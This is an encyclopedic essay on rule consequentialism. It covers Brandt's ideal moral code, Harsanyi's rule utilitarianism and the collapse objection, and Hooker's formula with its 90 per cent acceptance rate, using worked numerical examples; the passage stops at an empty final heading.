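# Rule consequentialism: Brandt, Harsanyi and Hooker's Ideal Code, Real World

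## What is rule consequentialism, and what did Brandt mean by an ideal moral code?

Rule consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is wrong if it violates the set of moral rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Its main rival, act consequentialism, holds that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have better consequences. The American philosopher Richard Brandt (1910–1997) and the economist John Harsanyi developed rule consequentialism in the second half of the twentieth century, and the philosopher Brad Hooker restated it in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000).

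In a 1963 essay, Brandt described a case in which you hire a boy to mow your lawn, and when he finishes he asks for the money you promised him. Suppose that paying him would produce 10 units of good, and that giving the money to somebody poorer would produce 11, even after subtracting the boy's disappointment and his loss of trust in you. An act consequentialist has to conclude that paying the boy is wrong, because the alternative would do more good. A rule consequentialist asks instead which rule about promises would do the most good if people generally accepted it. A rule that released people from a promise whenever they found a slightly better use for the money would make promises nearly worthless, since few boys would mow a lawn first and wait for their pay. A rule requiring people to keep their promises would do far more good. It forbids you to withhold the boy's wages, so withholding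 them is wrong, even though giving the money to the poorer person would do slightly more good.

Consequentialism is the family of theories that assess acts, rules or institutions solely by how good their consequences are. These theories differ on what counts as good. Utilitarians count only well-being. They add up the benefits and harms to everyone, giving equal benefits the same weight no matter who receives them. Other consequentialists also count justice, fairness or equality. Rule consequentialism that counts only well-being is called rule utilitarianism, the name Brandt and Harsanyi used. Hooker describes it in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* as the most prominent version of rule consequentialism.

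In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), Hooker ranks codes by their expected value because nobody can know in advance what a set of rules will bring about. A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A code with an 80 per cent chance of producing 100 units of good and a 20 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. It ranks above a code that is certain to produce 60 units of good, even though it might turn out worse. The probabilities must be those that the available evidence supports, not whatever somebody happens to believe.

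Hooker argues that rules should be judged by their expected value, not their actual value. He starts from John Stuart Mill's remark that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to suffer for it in some way, at least in conscience. If wrong acts are blameworthy, and nobody deserves blame for following rules whose bad effects nobody could foresee, then wrongness must depend on foreseeable effects. One could object that wrongness depends on actual results and only blame depends on foreseeable ones. Hooker replies that it is then hard to see what role wrongness still has. He grants that estimates of expected value will often be impressionistic, but thinks people can still make some informed judgements about rules, as legislators often say they do.

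### What makes an act wrong, and how to decide

Hardly any act consequentialists calculate the consequences of each act, or recommend doing so. A criterion of wrongness is an account of what makes acts wrong, whether or not anyone consults it, while a decision procedure is a way of working out what to do. A person can accept the act consequentialist criterion and still think that calculating would be a terrible way to decide.

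The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the reasons. People often do not know what their acts would lead to, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Even when they have the facts, they make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry or their own interests bias their calculations. People would also have little reason to trust one another if they all knew that the others favoured themselves and their families, and would lie, steal or break a promise whenever they had convinced themselves that it was for the best.

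D. H. Hodgson (1967), John Hospers (1972) and Harsanyi (1982) argued that trust would break down in a society where everyone constantly calculated consequences. Peter Singer and David Lewis, both writing in 1972, disagreed. Even if Singer and Lewis are right, people's ignorance and bias are strong reasons against constant calculation, as is the time and effort it takes.

Most act consequentialists advise people to decide, normally, by familiar rules: do not harm the innocent, do not steal, keep your promises, look after your family and friends. Rule consequentialists give nearly the same advice. One difference is that an act consequentialist, strictly speaking, should recommend whatever procedure is best for each individual, which may vary from person to person, while a rule consequentialist usually looks for a single code for a whole society. In practice, act consequentialists mostly ignore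 this difference. The two views overlap so much that historians disagree about how to classify G. E. Moore, the early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher, who judged acts by their consequences but warned more strongly than most against departing from the rules.

Act and rule consequentialists would both bring people up to pay the wages they owe without stopping to calculate, but they still disagree about the criterion of right action. If you pay the boy, the act consequentialist has to say that you followed a good habit but acted wrongly on this occasion, while the rule consequentialist says that you acted rightly. The disagreement seems more serious when a murder would produce slightly more good than anything else the murderer could do, because the act consequentialist criterion implies that the murder is not wrong. That criterion also makes some seemingly innocent acts wrong, such as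 a mother giving her child something that would have done a stranger slightly more good.

Some philosophers see a further difficulty in recommending rules for decisions while judging acts without them. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, calls the combination potentially problematic. If the best decision procedure leads you to do one thing when another act would in fact have the best consequences, you are required both to use the procedure and not to do what it picks out. These requirements are consistent, because a good method can sometimes give the wrong answer, as a reliable medical test does. Consequentialists such as Julia Driver have replied to the charge explicitly. But someone who follows the theory's advice well can still act wrongly. Rule consequentialists avoid this problem because they use the same rules for deciding and for judging.

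### From Berkeley to Brandt

The idea is older than its name. Hooker calls the philosopher George Berkeley arguably the first rule consequentialist. In *Passive Obedience* (1712), a tract against resisting the supreme power, Berkeley argued that whoever frames moral laws should look only to the public good, but that in daily life "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

Sustained debate about the theory began only in the 1950s. The 2008 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists Stephen Toulmin, J. O. Urmson, Jonathan Harrison, J. D. Mabbott and Marcus Singer among the writers of that decade whom philosophers often class as rule consequentialists. In a 1953 article, Urmson read Mill as holding that an act is right if it accords with a moral rule, and that a rule is correct if recognising it promotes the ultimate end. Readers had generally taken Mill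 to judge each act by its own results, and scholars still disagree about whether he held the view Urmson described. Brandt took Urmson's formula as the starting point for his own theory.

Brandt taught at Swarthmore College and then at the University of Michigan. Unusually for a moral philosopher of the time, he spent three summers in the 1940s on a Hopi reservation and published a study of Hopi ethics in 1954. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart, the best-known defender of the rival theory, credits Brandt with the term "act-utilitarianism".

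In Brandt's first version of the theory, in the textbook *Ethical Theory* (1959), an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would produce the most good if people complied with them. Complying means acting as a rule requires, for whatever reason. By 1963, in "Toward a Credible Form of Utilitarianism", Brandt had come to regard this compliance test as empty. If only the results of compliance matter, no code can do better than the single rule "perform the act with the best consequences". The test would select that rule, which would again require withholding the boy's wages.

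The solution was to ask what would follow if people with ordinary limitations learned and believed in a code. Brandt required that people of average intelligence be able to learn the rules, and he assumed only as much obedience as ordinarily conscientious people would give. Under these conditions, the code will cover recurring conflicts of interest, such as those over promises, debts, gratitude to parents and injury to others. It will have few rules and no petty ones. It will not make unbearable demands, because people would then stop taking moral obligation seriously. It will also leave little to discretion, since people bend vague rules in their own favour. Brandt's example is a college dormitory, where a rule against playing music that disturbs others would be enough for perfect students, but real students need a rule against playing music after ten.

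Brandt then found fault with this version as well. In a society where everyone is of ordinary conscientiousness, nobody does great wrong, so the best code for it might be close to pacifism and would be of little use against violent people. A code that would be excellent if everyone adopted it can also do harm if only some people do. Brandt's example was the Hopi, who made an ailing father's care the duty of the household he was born into. Perhaps it would be best if everyone held his children responsible instead. But if the members of that household dropped their recognised duty for that reason, nobody would look after him. So Brandt stopped assuming ordinary conscientiousness, and asked which learnable rules would do most good if everyone in the agent's society recognised them as binding, except where people already had settled moral convictions. This repair is awkward because it lets existing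 opinion, including bad opinion, shape the test that is supposed to judge it.

### The ideal moral code

The best-known version of Brandt's theory, which he developed in "Some Merits of One Form of Rule-Utilitarianism" (1967), is simpler. According to Rosati (2005), in *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)*, it holds that an act is right if and only if the ideal moral code for the society would not prohibit it. A code is ideal if no rival code would do more good per person by having "currency" in that society.

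For a code to have currency, a high proportion of the society's adults must subscribe to its rules and also recognise that other people accept them. Rosati gives no percentage for "a high proportion", though the Hopi case suggests that the percentage can change which code comes out best. Recognition matters because much of a rule's benefit depends on people knowing that others accept it. The boy mows the lawn before he is paid because he believes the adults around him think they must pay. If they all thought so but he didn't know, he would ask for the money first.

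Brandt also applied the ideal code to a case of secret killing. If you could kill your ailing father in secret, and his death would leave everyone else better off, the act consequentialist criterion seems to make killing him your duty. Secrecy removes the usual reply that the killing would set a bad example. But a society's moral code cannot itself be secret. If it permitted hidden killings of this sort, every old person would know it, and their fear would count against the code. Brandt concluded that the code that does most good would not permit such killings.

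The same case shows why the change from compliance to acceptance matters. Accepting a rule, or internalising it, means having the motives and beliefs that go with it, and being disposed to feel guilty for breaking it and to blame others who do. Acceptance usually leads to compliance, but it has other effects too. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that merely thinking about a set of rules might make people happier by reassuring them. Accepted rules also deter some acts and create incentives for others. A compliance test leaves out any effects that do not come from people obeying the rules.

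It also leaves out the costs of getting people to internalise a code. Somebody has to teach the code, and learners have to master its rules and curb their own inclinations. Once they have internalised it, they feel guilty when they break it, and they give up freedoms they would otherwise have. Brandt discussed these internalisation costs repeatedly in his publications from 1963 on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example of how they can reverse the ranking of two codes. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and its expected value once people have accepted it is n. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and its expected value once accepted is n + 5.

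| | Expected value once accepted | Cost of instilling it | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | n | 1 | n − 1 |
| Code B | n + 5 | 7 | n − 2 |

Considering only life under each code, B is better by 5 units. But instilling B uses up 6 more units than instilling A, so A is better overall by 1. The numbers are invented, and the example doesn't show that simple codes are always better. If instilling B had used up only 5 units in total, B would have been better, with n units to A's n − 1. Still, the burden of teaching counts against each added exception or sacrifice, which must do enough good to outweigh it. This burden counts most against rules that demand large and repeated sacrifices for strangers, because children start out caring mostly about themselves and a few others.

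Rule consequentialists disagree about whom we should imagine being taught the code. If it is the adults of an existing society, the cost of a code includes the cost of talking them out of the one they have. Hooker thinks this would corrupt the test. Where people have grown up believing that women should be subservient to men, their resistance would count against a non-sexist code, so the prejudice would be partly protected just because people held it. The ideal code might also have differed between Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, because racial equality would have been harder to establish in one than in the other. Hooker therefore counts the cost of teaching children who have no moral code yet. Others, including Dale Miller, accept that the right code can vary between societies. Brandt's formula ties the code to a particular society, and he held that its existing institutions, even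 imperfect ones, can create obligations and partly determine which code would do the most good there.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt took up the question of why anyone should care about the ideal code, and redefined it as a code that people would choose. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which involves repeatedly and vividly picturing all the relevant available information. On this account, an act is wrong if it would violate the moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. Brandt assumed that these people have ordinary concerns, for themselves and for others, and roughly equal bargaining power. Harsanyi instead had them choose without knowing who they would be.

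The argument from choice to utilitarianism is most direct when the chooser is perfectly benevolent. In a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt says that such a person will support the system that maximises the expectable happiness of all sentient creatures, after counting lost freedom, guilt and the effort of moral education against it. That system is the ideal code, with the burdens of internalising it taken into account. But the conclusion depends heavily on the chooser's benevolence. Full information does not by itself make people care equally about everyone, and a well-informed chooser with ordinary selfish concerns might prefer a code that suits people like herself. Brandt argued that fully rational people would still choose a code that broadly maximises welfare.

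Critics also object to the idea of rational desire. Rosati reports that some think a smoker's craving might survive any amount of vivid information, and that one could still reasonably ask whether smoking is rational. If so, one could also ask whether a code that fully informed people would choose is the right one. This objection applies to Brandt's argument for the ideal code, but a rule consequentialist who defends the theory on other grounds, as Hooker does, can accept it.

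## Does rule consequentialism collapse into act consequentialism?

Brandt gave up the compliance test in 1963 because it seemed to select a single rule, "perform the act with the best consequences". Two years later, in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism*, the philosopher David Lyons argued more generally that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. For example, a rule might require people to pay the wages they have promised, even though breaking it would do more good in certain circumstances, C. Then "pay the wages you promised, except in C" looks like a better rule, because complying with it would do more good in C and as much good everywhere else. The amended rule needs another exception for any further case in which breaking it would do more good. Once it has all its exceptions, the rule requires exactly what act consequentialism requires.

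If Lyons is right, rule consequentialism has no purpose. It would require you to withhold the boy's wages after all, and you would need an enormous set of rules to reach a conclusion that act consequentialists reach directly.

Rules about walking on the grass seem to be a counterexample to the collapse. If a few people cut across a lawn, they save time and do no damage, but if everyone does it, the grass dies. Act consequentialism permits the first few crossings, while a rule for everybody seems to forbid them all. Lyons replied that crossing a lawn after hundreds of people have crossed it is a different kind of act from crossing it when hardly anyone has. The rule "Don't cross once n people have crossed" permits the same crossings as act consequentialism.

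In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart takes Lyons's argument further. Unforeseen situations will arise under any rule, so Smart thinks that only the rule "maximize probable benefit" can be relied on to match act utilitarianism everywhere. He treats separately the cases in which the best act for each person depends on what the others do, and nobody knows what they will do. In *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, R. M. Hare also holds that rule utilitarianism is practically equivalent to act utilitarianism if its rules are specific enough.

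*規則帰結主義を巡る論争* (Yoshimura 2024), a Japanese survey of the debate, sets out three codes that Hooker distinguishes, each of which would make rule consequentialism agree with act consequentialism. The first consists of the single rule "always maximise the expected good". The second keeps the familiar rules but adds to each "except when breaking this rule would maximise the good". The third gives each rule a long list of specific exceptions, covering every case in which breaking it would do more good. To avoid collapse, a rule consequentialist has to show that the ideal code is none of these.

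### Harsanyi's utilitarians

Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule Utilitarianism and Decision Theory*, used the theory of rational choice to argue that the claim that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent is "definitely false". He describes both kinds of utilitarian as trying to maximise social utility, which he defines as the average utility of everyone in the society.

He derives this definition from his equiprobability model, which he first published in 1953. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him rich. That is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, the millionaire must choose between the systems as if he had an equal chance of occupying every position in each. If a society has n people with utilities U₁, U₂, … Uₙ, he has a 1/n chance of ending up with each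 of these utilities. His expected utility is therefore

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

which is the average utility of the society. A rational chooser prefers the system with the higher average.

Suppose one system gives three people utilities of 90, 50 and 10, and another gives each of them 45. The averages are 50 and 45, so Harsanyi's chooser picks the unequal system. John Rawls, who independently proposed a very similar model, had people choose the system whose worst position is best, which here is the equal one. Harsanyi thought it irrational to choose this way.

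Rawls and other critics objected that Harsanyi measures utility by the risks people will take, and that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these risks are evidence of how much people want things. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, perhaps because he badly needs the money for a deposit on a car, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5.

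Harsanyi counts the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and he excludes malicious ones. In *On Preferences and Promises* (1985), Donald Regan asks why it should be good for you to satisfy preferences you don't have. This is a difficulty for Harsanyi's idea of utility, but it doesn't favour either act or rule utilitarianism, because both maximise the same quantity.

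Harsanyi describes people as choosing strategies, which are plans for what to do in every situation they might face. Act and rule utilitarians differ in whose strategies they take as given. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's strategy as given, including those of other utilitarians, and chooses the strategy of her own that will do the most good. A rule utilitarian takes as given only the strategies of people who are not rule utilitarians. She assumes that all rule utilitarians will follow the same strategy, and chooses the one that will do the most good if they all follow it. *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985) describes her as choosing between whole moral codes, rather than between individual acts as an act utilitarian does.

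### Promises

Harsanyi thought the main advantage of rule utilitarianism lay in what he called the expectation and incentive effects. The expectation effect of a rule about promises is how it changes people's confidence in predicting what others will do and their sense of security about the future. The incentive effect is how it changes what they are willing to do because of a promise, such as mowing a lawn before being paid.

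An act utilitarian considering breaking a promise can count only the damage from that one breach, and a single breach usually does little to weaken trust. A rule utilitarian must ask what would happen if everyone knew that the moral rule permitted such breaches. Harsanyi assumes everyone would know, because anybody could in principle work out which rule is best.

This directly answers Lyons, who assumed that an added exception changes only what people do in the exceptional cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 boys mow lawns for a promised wage, and each arrangement does 10 units of good. In 10 of these cases, the householder could do 1 more unit of good by giving the money to someone else. A rule that allowed this exception would gain 10 units if all the boys kept mowing, but it would lose 20 if just two refused to mow because they had heard of the exception.

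Regan thinks Harsanyi underestimates act utilitarians. He imagines two friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree on Friday to have lunch on Monday. On Monday Damon wakes with a mild hangover, fails to reach Pythias by telephone, and goes back to bed. Regan thinks most people would excuse him, and that ordinary morality lets people break promises more often than philosophers suppose. Pythias can still rely on such promises without being certain that Damon will come, because a chance of about 50 per cent may be enough to make it worth going to the restaurant. For promises between strangers, Regan points out that businesses rely on reputation and the law, which also give act utilitarians reasons to keep their promises.

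Regan's example shows that act utilitarians could make useful promises, which Harsanyi had seemed to deny. But it doesn't show that act and rule utilitarianism coincide, and Regan agrees that they differ. He suspects that the benefits of deciding case by case whether to break a promise would outweigh a slight loss of confidence in promises. If he is right about lunches, the best rule for them has broad exceptions. The best rule about wages may still be strict, because the boy has already done the work when the householder decides whether to pay.

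A compliance test can take account of these effects only if it assumes, as Harsanyi does, that everyone knows what the rule is.

### Voting

Harsanyi also argued that rule utilitarians can coordinate better than act utilitarians, which he called the coordination effect. In one of his examples, 1,000 people support a measure, 800 will vote against it, and voting is slightly inconvenient. An act utilitarian supporter will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, since only then does her vote decide the result. Harsanyi concluded that most supporters would stay at home and the measure would fail. Rule utilitarians have to choose between a rule that all supporters vote and a rule that none do, so they all vote and the measure passes.

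This wastes 199 votes. If each supporter instead voted with probability 0.85, the measure would almost certainly pass and about 150 people could stay at home. Harsanyi's argument assumes that the rules cannot leave each supporter's decision to chance in this way.

Hare thinks act utilitarians can condemn a person who stays at home on the grounds that enough others will vote. The voters have a strong desire that others not take advantage of their public spirit, and Hare holds that frustrating this desire harms them even if they never find out. This makes act and rule consequentialism agree more often, but only where the desire is strong enough to outweigh the inconvenience of voting.

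In 1980, Harsanyi described a case in which all 1,000 voters favour a measure, but it passes only if every one of them votes, and they cannot communicate. He gave no other figures, so suppose for illustration that the measure is worth 10,000 units and each person loses 1 unit by voting. If each of the others votes independently with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all 999 of them vote is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 23,000. One more vote is then worth about 10,000 ÷ 23,000 = 0.44 units, which is less than the 1 unit lost by voting, so an act utilitarian stays at home. If all 1,000 voted, as rule utilitarians would, the net gain would be 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 units.

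The result depends heavily on the assumed probability. If each of the others votes with a probability of 0.999, the chance that they all vote is about 37 per cent, and one more vote is worth about 3,700 units. Act utilitarians who trust one another this much will vote too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this criticism in the blog post *Consequentialism and Voting*. Harsanyi wrote that an act utilitarian would vote only if he was "reasonably sure" that all the others would, but Schwarz, who supposes the measure is worth 2,000 units, calculates that a 1 in 2,000 chance is enough.

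Schwarz adds that it can be a mistake for everyone to try to vote. Suppose that all 1,000 set out to vote in the 10,000-unit case, but each has a 0.5 per cent chance of forgetting or falling ill. The chance that all of them turn up is less than 1 per cent, and on average the group will lose about 930 units by trying. But this also suggests a reply for Harsanyi, because the two theories still disagree, although now the act utilitarian is the one who votes. A rule utilitarian who knew how unreliable people were would choose the rule "stay at home", while an act utilitarian who expected the others to try would vote, because she would calculate that her own vote was worth about 67 units.

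A further problem for act utilitarians came up in the comments on Schwarz's post. If everyone expects the others to vote, each does best by voting, but if everyone expects the others to stay at home, each does best by staying at home. Schwarz is tempted to say that ideal act utilitarians must aim at the better of these two patterns, but admits that standard decision theory doesn't require them to. Harsanyi was therefore wrong to think that act utilitarians would probably fail to pass the measure whenever they had some doubt about one another, but right that their theory doesn't guarantee success.

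### Two people and two buttons

The same point is easier to see with only two people. Allan Gibbard raised it against the equivalence claim in 1965, and Regan develops it in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
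| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose that neither pushes, which produces a value of 6. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Both have therefore done what act utilitarianism requires, even though they would have been guaranteed a value of 10 if both had followed the rule "push".

Lyons's method would amend this rule to "push, unless the other person does not push". But if neither pushes, both have complied with the amended rule, and they get only 6. The exception makes the rule worse, even though it applies only where breaking the original rule would do more good. This reply works for compliance alone. It considers only what Whiff and Poof do and what results, not their feelings, education or trust in each other.

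J. L. Mackie, defending act utilitarianism, argued that rational and well-meaning people who understood such a situation would obviously choose the best combination of actions. Regan agreed that Whiff and Poof should both push, but replied that this doesn't follow from the act utilitarian principle, because they also satisfy that principle when neither pushes.

Rule utilitarianism has its own difficulty here, because the rule "push" requires Whiff to push even if Poof doesn't, and the result is then 0. Harsanyi avoids this when Poof is not a rule utilitarian, because Whiff can then treat Poof's behaviour as given and not push. But a rule utilitarian among people with other views has nobody to coordinate with, so in such cases he will decide just as an act utilitarian would.

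A rule utilitarian also has to find out who the other rule utilitarians are. Regan points out that it isn't enough to identify people who are rational and kind, because some of them will be act utilitarians or follow a religious code. The problem is also circular, because the others are trying to find out the same thing about him. Regan believes that it can be solved in principle, but accepts that his solution assumes completely unrealistic conditions. Harsanyi regarded such coordination problems as rare and unimportant, and relied mainly on expectations and incentives.

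### Rules that people can learn

Hooker's reply to the collapse objection requires judging codes by the consequences of people accepting them, rather than of people complying with them. He considers what people would be like if they had been brought up on each of the codes that match act consequentialism.

People who accepted the single rule "always maximise the expected good" would have the same reasons to distrust one another as people who constantly calculated consequences, and would work hard to protect themselves. The rule would also be hard to teach because it is so abstract.

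Adding the clause "except when breaking this rule would maximise the good" to familiar rules would cause much the same distrust. The clause is easy to memorise, but somebody who wants a neighbour's bicycle can easily convince himself that he would make better use of it, and the neighbour knows this.

A long list of specific exceptions would leave less to each person's judgement, but the internalisation costs would be enormous. Although Hare is an act utilitarian, he also thinks moral education must rely on general principles, because pupils cannot draw very fine distinctions and nobody can foresee the situations they will face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that every further exception gives people another opportunity to persuade themselves that it applies to them, when they just stand to gain by stealing. Other people then feel less sure that their property is safe.

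If this is right, the ideal code has a limited number of fairly simple rules, and it doesn't demand enormous sacrifices for strangers. Following it will sometimes do less good than an alternative would, and critics have called it incoherent to follow the code anyway. The code requires you to pay the boy, and it lets you spend some time on your own projects when you could do more good by helping others. Both choices are wrong according to act consequentialism, so the two theories do not coincide.

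How much rule consequentialism differs from act consequentialism depends on facts about human beings. If people could learn any code without effort and never deceived themselves in their own favour, much of Hooker's case against long lists of exceptions would disappear. The best code for such people might agree with act consequentialism much more often, though the two theories would still differ in the example of Whiff and Poof. Hooker can accept this, because he is looking for a code that human beings could learn.

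## What is Hooker's ideal code, and how many people must accept it?

According to Hooker's formula, which Driver (2002) quotes in full in a review of *Ideal Code, Real World*, an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Expected value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, minus all the costs of getting people to internalise the code. If several codes tie for best, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts are wrong.

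### The formula clause by clause

Under Hooker's formula, an act is wrong only if the code forbids it, so people usually have several permissible options, even when some would do more good than others. Act consequentialism permits a choice only in the rare case where two or more acts tie for doing the most good.

The formula refers to internalisation because compliance leaves out too much, including trust and the burdens of teaching. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* adds a further reason. Suppose people would always comply with the rule "maximise the good" only if they cared equally about everyone. It may be impossible to make them care about strangers as much as they care about their children, so the only way to achieve this might be to weaken their love for their children. Everybody would then obey the rule, but nobody would feel strongly about anything, and a test based only on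 compliance would not count that as a loss.

"Everyone everywhere" makes the code a single morality for all human beings, whereas Brandt's ideal code belonged to a particular society. In a later defence of the theory, *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher (2008) explain that the people who accept the code must include the same large share of every social and economic group in each society. The cost of a strict rule about helping the needy therefore includes the cost of instilling it in the poor as well as the rich, so a code designed only for the rich might require more of them.

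The phrase "each new generation" excludes the burden of unlearning sexist or racist rules from the assessment of a code's consequences. Hooker also excludes any future generation that genetic engineering or another breakthrough has made much easier to teach, since the ideal code for them might be far more demanding than ours.

John Andrews, Robert Ehman and Andrew Moore have each raised a puzzle about this clause. Somebody has to teach the first generation of children. If the teachers already accept the ideal code, it is unclear how they came to accept it. If they don't, they will have to teach rules that conflict with their own, and Hooker wanted to leave out the cost of that conflict. He lists this as an open problem. One could answer that the test concerns a society that has already passed the code down for some time, so each generation of teachers learned it as children. But then the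 test leaves out the cost of getting from our society to that one, however large it is.

Driver reports that Hooker favours an objective-list theory of well-being, on which things such as friendship or knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. He gives some priority to the worst off because maximizing total well-being may leave a few people in misery. He prefers this to valuing equality itself, since blinding everyone who can see would make eyesight equal without benefiting anyone. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* illustrates the effect of this priority with two codes for a society of 10,000 people in group A and 100,000 in group B.

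| | Well-being of each person in A | Well-being of each person in B | Simple total | Total with group A counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 1 | 10 | 1,010,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Second code | 8 | 9 | 980,000 | 1,060,000 |

The first code has the higher unweighted total, but the second scores higher if the well-being of the worst off counts double, or has any weight above about 1.43. The theory does not specify the weight, and Hooker worries that any extra weight may compromise impartiality. He adopted the priority clause hesitantly and later called the matter unresolved.

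The clause about ties rests on an argument from caution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, social changes regularly have unexpected consequences, and these usually seem to be bad. The further a new code departs from the existing one, the more of these consequences it could have. Estimates of expected value are so rough that many codes may appear to tie, and conventional morality could then decide between them. But it can't justify keeping a rule that clearly does more harm than an alternative, because the two aren't tied.

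### What the code contains

Hooker expects the ideal code to look familiar. Its main rules are these:

- Do not injure innocent people, steal, break promises or lie.
- Give special weight to your family and friends when you decide how to use your own resources.
- Do good for others generally, with some priority for the worse off, until your sacrifices add up to something significant.
- Prevent disasters, up to the same limit, even if you have to break other rules.

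To discourage free-riding, Hooker and Fletcher add that the rules do not require you to show kindness or self-denying restraint towards people who refuse to show you the same.

Hooker defends the rule about family by arguing that every child needs somebody who knows it well and takes responsibility for it over many years, and that parents are normally the most willing to do this. Parents who follow the rule will often spend time or money on their own children when it would have helped a stranger more, but Hooker thinks the world will be less miserable if every child has such a person. He argues similarly that if the code requires people to favour their friends, and does not merely permit it, they can be more confident that their friends will look out for them.

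Under Hooker's rule about helping others, you may stop helping once your sacrifices over your whole life add up to something significant. If the rule applied to each gift separately, it would be far more demanding, because the giver nearly always loses less from one more small donation than somebody else gains, even after hundreds of donations. Hooker admits that "significant" is vague, but thinks that a precise limit would be too inflexible.

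Driver doubts that this limit is in the right place. She imagines that Molly could save hundreds of children from going blind by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam. Hooker's rule seems to let her keep her money, although many people think personal projects should sometimes give way to a greater good. In fact, the rule requires Molly to keep giving until her total sacrifice over her lifetime is significant, but it lets her stop then even if she could save more children. Hooker accepts this, because any limit on required sacrifice means that a person may at some point justifiably refuse to give more.

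### Why 90 per cent?

Hooker takes "the overwhelming majority" to mean 90 per cent, as Brandt had also done. If everyone fully accepted rules against violence and theft and always obeyed them, there would be almost nobody to punish. Rules about punishment would still take effort to teach but would bring hardly any benefit, so the ideal code would leave them out, and we would have no guidance about murderers and thieves. If we instead imagine that 10 per cent of people do not accept the code, there is a reason to include rules for deterring criminals and keeping dangerous people off the streets.

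A much lower figure would give up the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society. Hooker chose 90 per cent as a compromise between these two considerations. He thinks the other 10 per cent are morally mistaken and not entitled to reject the code. The formula allows for them so that the code can include rules for dealing with them.

These considerations support a high figure short of 100 per cent, but they don't favour 90 over 89 or 91. Hooker and Fletcher concede this and suggest that "approximately 90%" would have been better. They think the arbitrariness matters very little if the rules the test selects are plausible.

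### Ridge's alternative

Michael Ridge argued in 2006 that something as important as the basis of morality should not depend on an arbitrary number. He also thought rules designed for 90 per cent acceptance could be wrong for a society where far fewer people accept them. For example, if nearly everyone already accepts good rules, urging people to accept them seems arrogant, and the ideal code might forbid it. If only 60 per cent accept them, urging others to do so might be your duty.

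Under Ridge's solution, variable-rate rule utilitarianism, a code's value is the average of its estimated values at every level of acceptance. Averaging can change the result, as an invented example with just two levels shows. Suppose code P requires people to believe what strangers say, while code Q requires them to check first. P saves trouble where nearly everyone is honest, but it helps cheats where only half are.

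| | Value at 90% acceptance | Value at 50% acceptance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code P | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Code Q | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |

If we compare the codes at a fixed rate of 90 per cent, we choose P, because its 100 units are more than Q's 95. Q has the higher average, because it produces 5 fewer units than P at the higher rate but 40 more at the lower one.

Hooker and Fletcher reply that the fixed-rate code can handle Ridge's 60 per cent society. Its rule about doing good for others already requires you to urge others to accept good rules, up to the limit on sacrifice, if this would benefit people and you could not do more good in some other way. This is a good answer where low acceptance calls for more help, but it is less useful for a rule such as "take strangers at their word", which itself does harm when too few people accept it.

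They also object that a single freak result can distort an average. Suppose one code is worth 100 at acceptance rates of 1, 50 and 100 per cent, while another is worth −10 at the two lower rates and 323 at 100 per cent. The second code has the higher average, 101, although it is much worse at two of the three rates. But using a fixed rate is even more vulnerable to this problem, because a code with excellent results at 90 per cent and terrible results at every other rate would be chosen.

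An obvious fix is to weight each acceptance rate by its probability. If 90 and 50 per cent are the only possible rates for codes P and Q, P has the higher expected value only when the chance of reaching 90 per cent is more than 8 in 9. This avoids choosing a rate arbitrarily, but it requires estimates of the probabilities.

Hooker and Fletcher also complain that comparing three codes at 100 acceptance rates would take 300 estimates and three averages. Ridge thinks we could often see without calculating that one code is better at almost every rate. Hooker and Fletcher admit that their own comparisons involve an enormous amount of guesswork.

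Their last objection concerns the rules Ridge's test would select. Ridge expects these to be conditional, requiring one thing when most others accept the code and another when few do. Hooker and Fletcher suppose that such a code would require enormous sacrifices for the needy from anyone living among people who do little to help, as we arguably do. This may not follow, because Ridge also counts the burdens of getting people to internalise a code, and a rule demanding enormous sacrifices would be very burdensome to instil.

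### What the other 10 per cent believe

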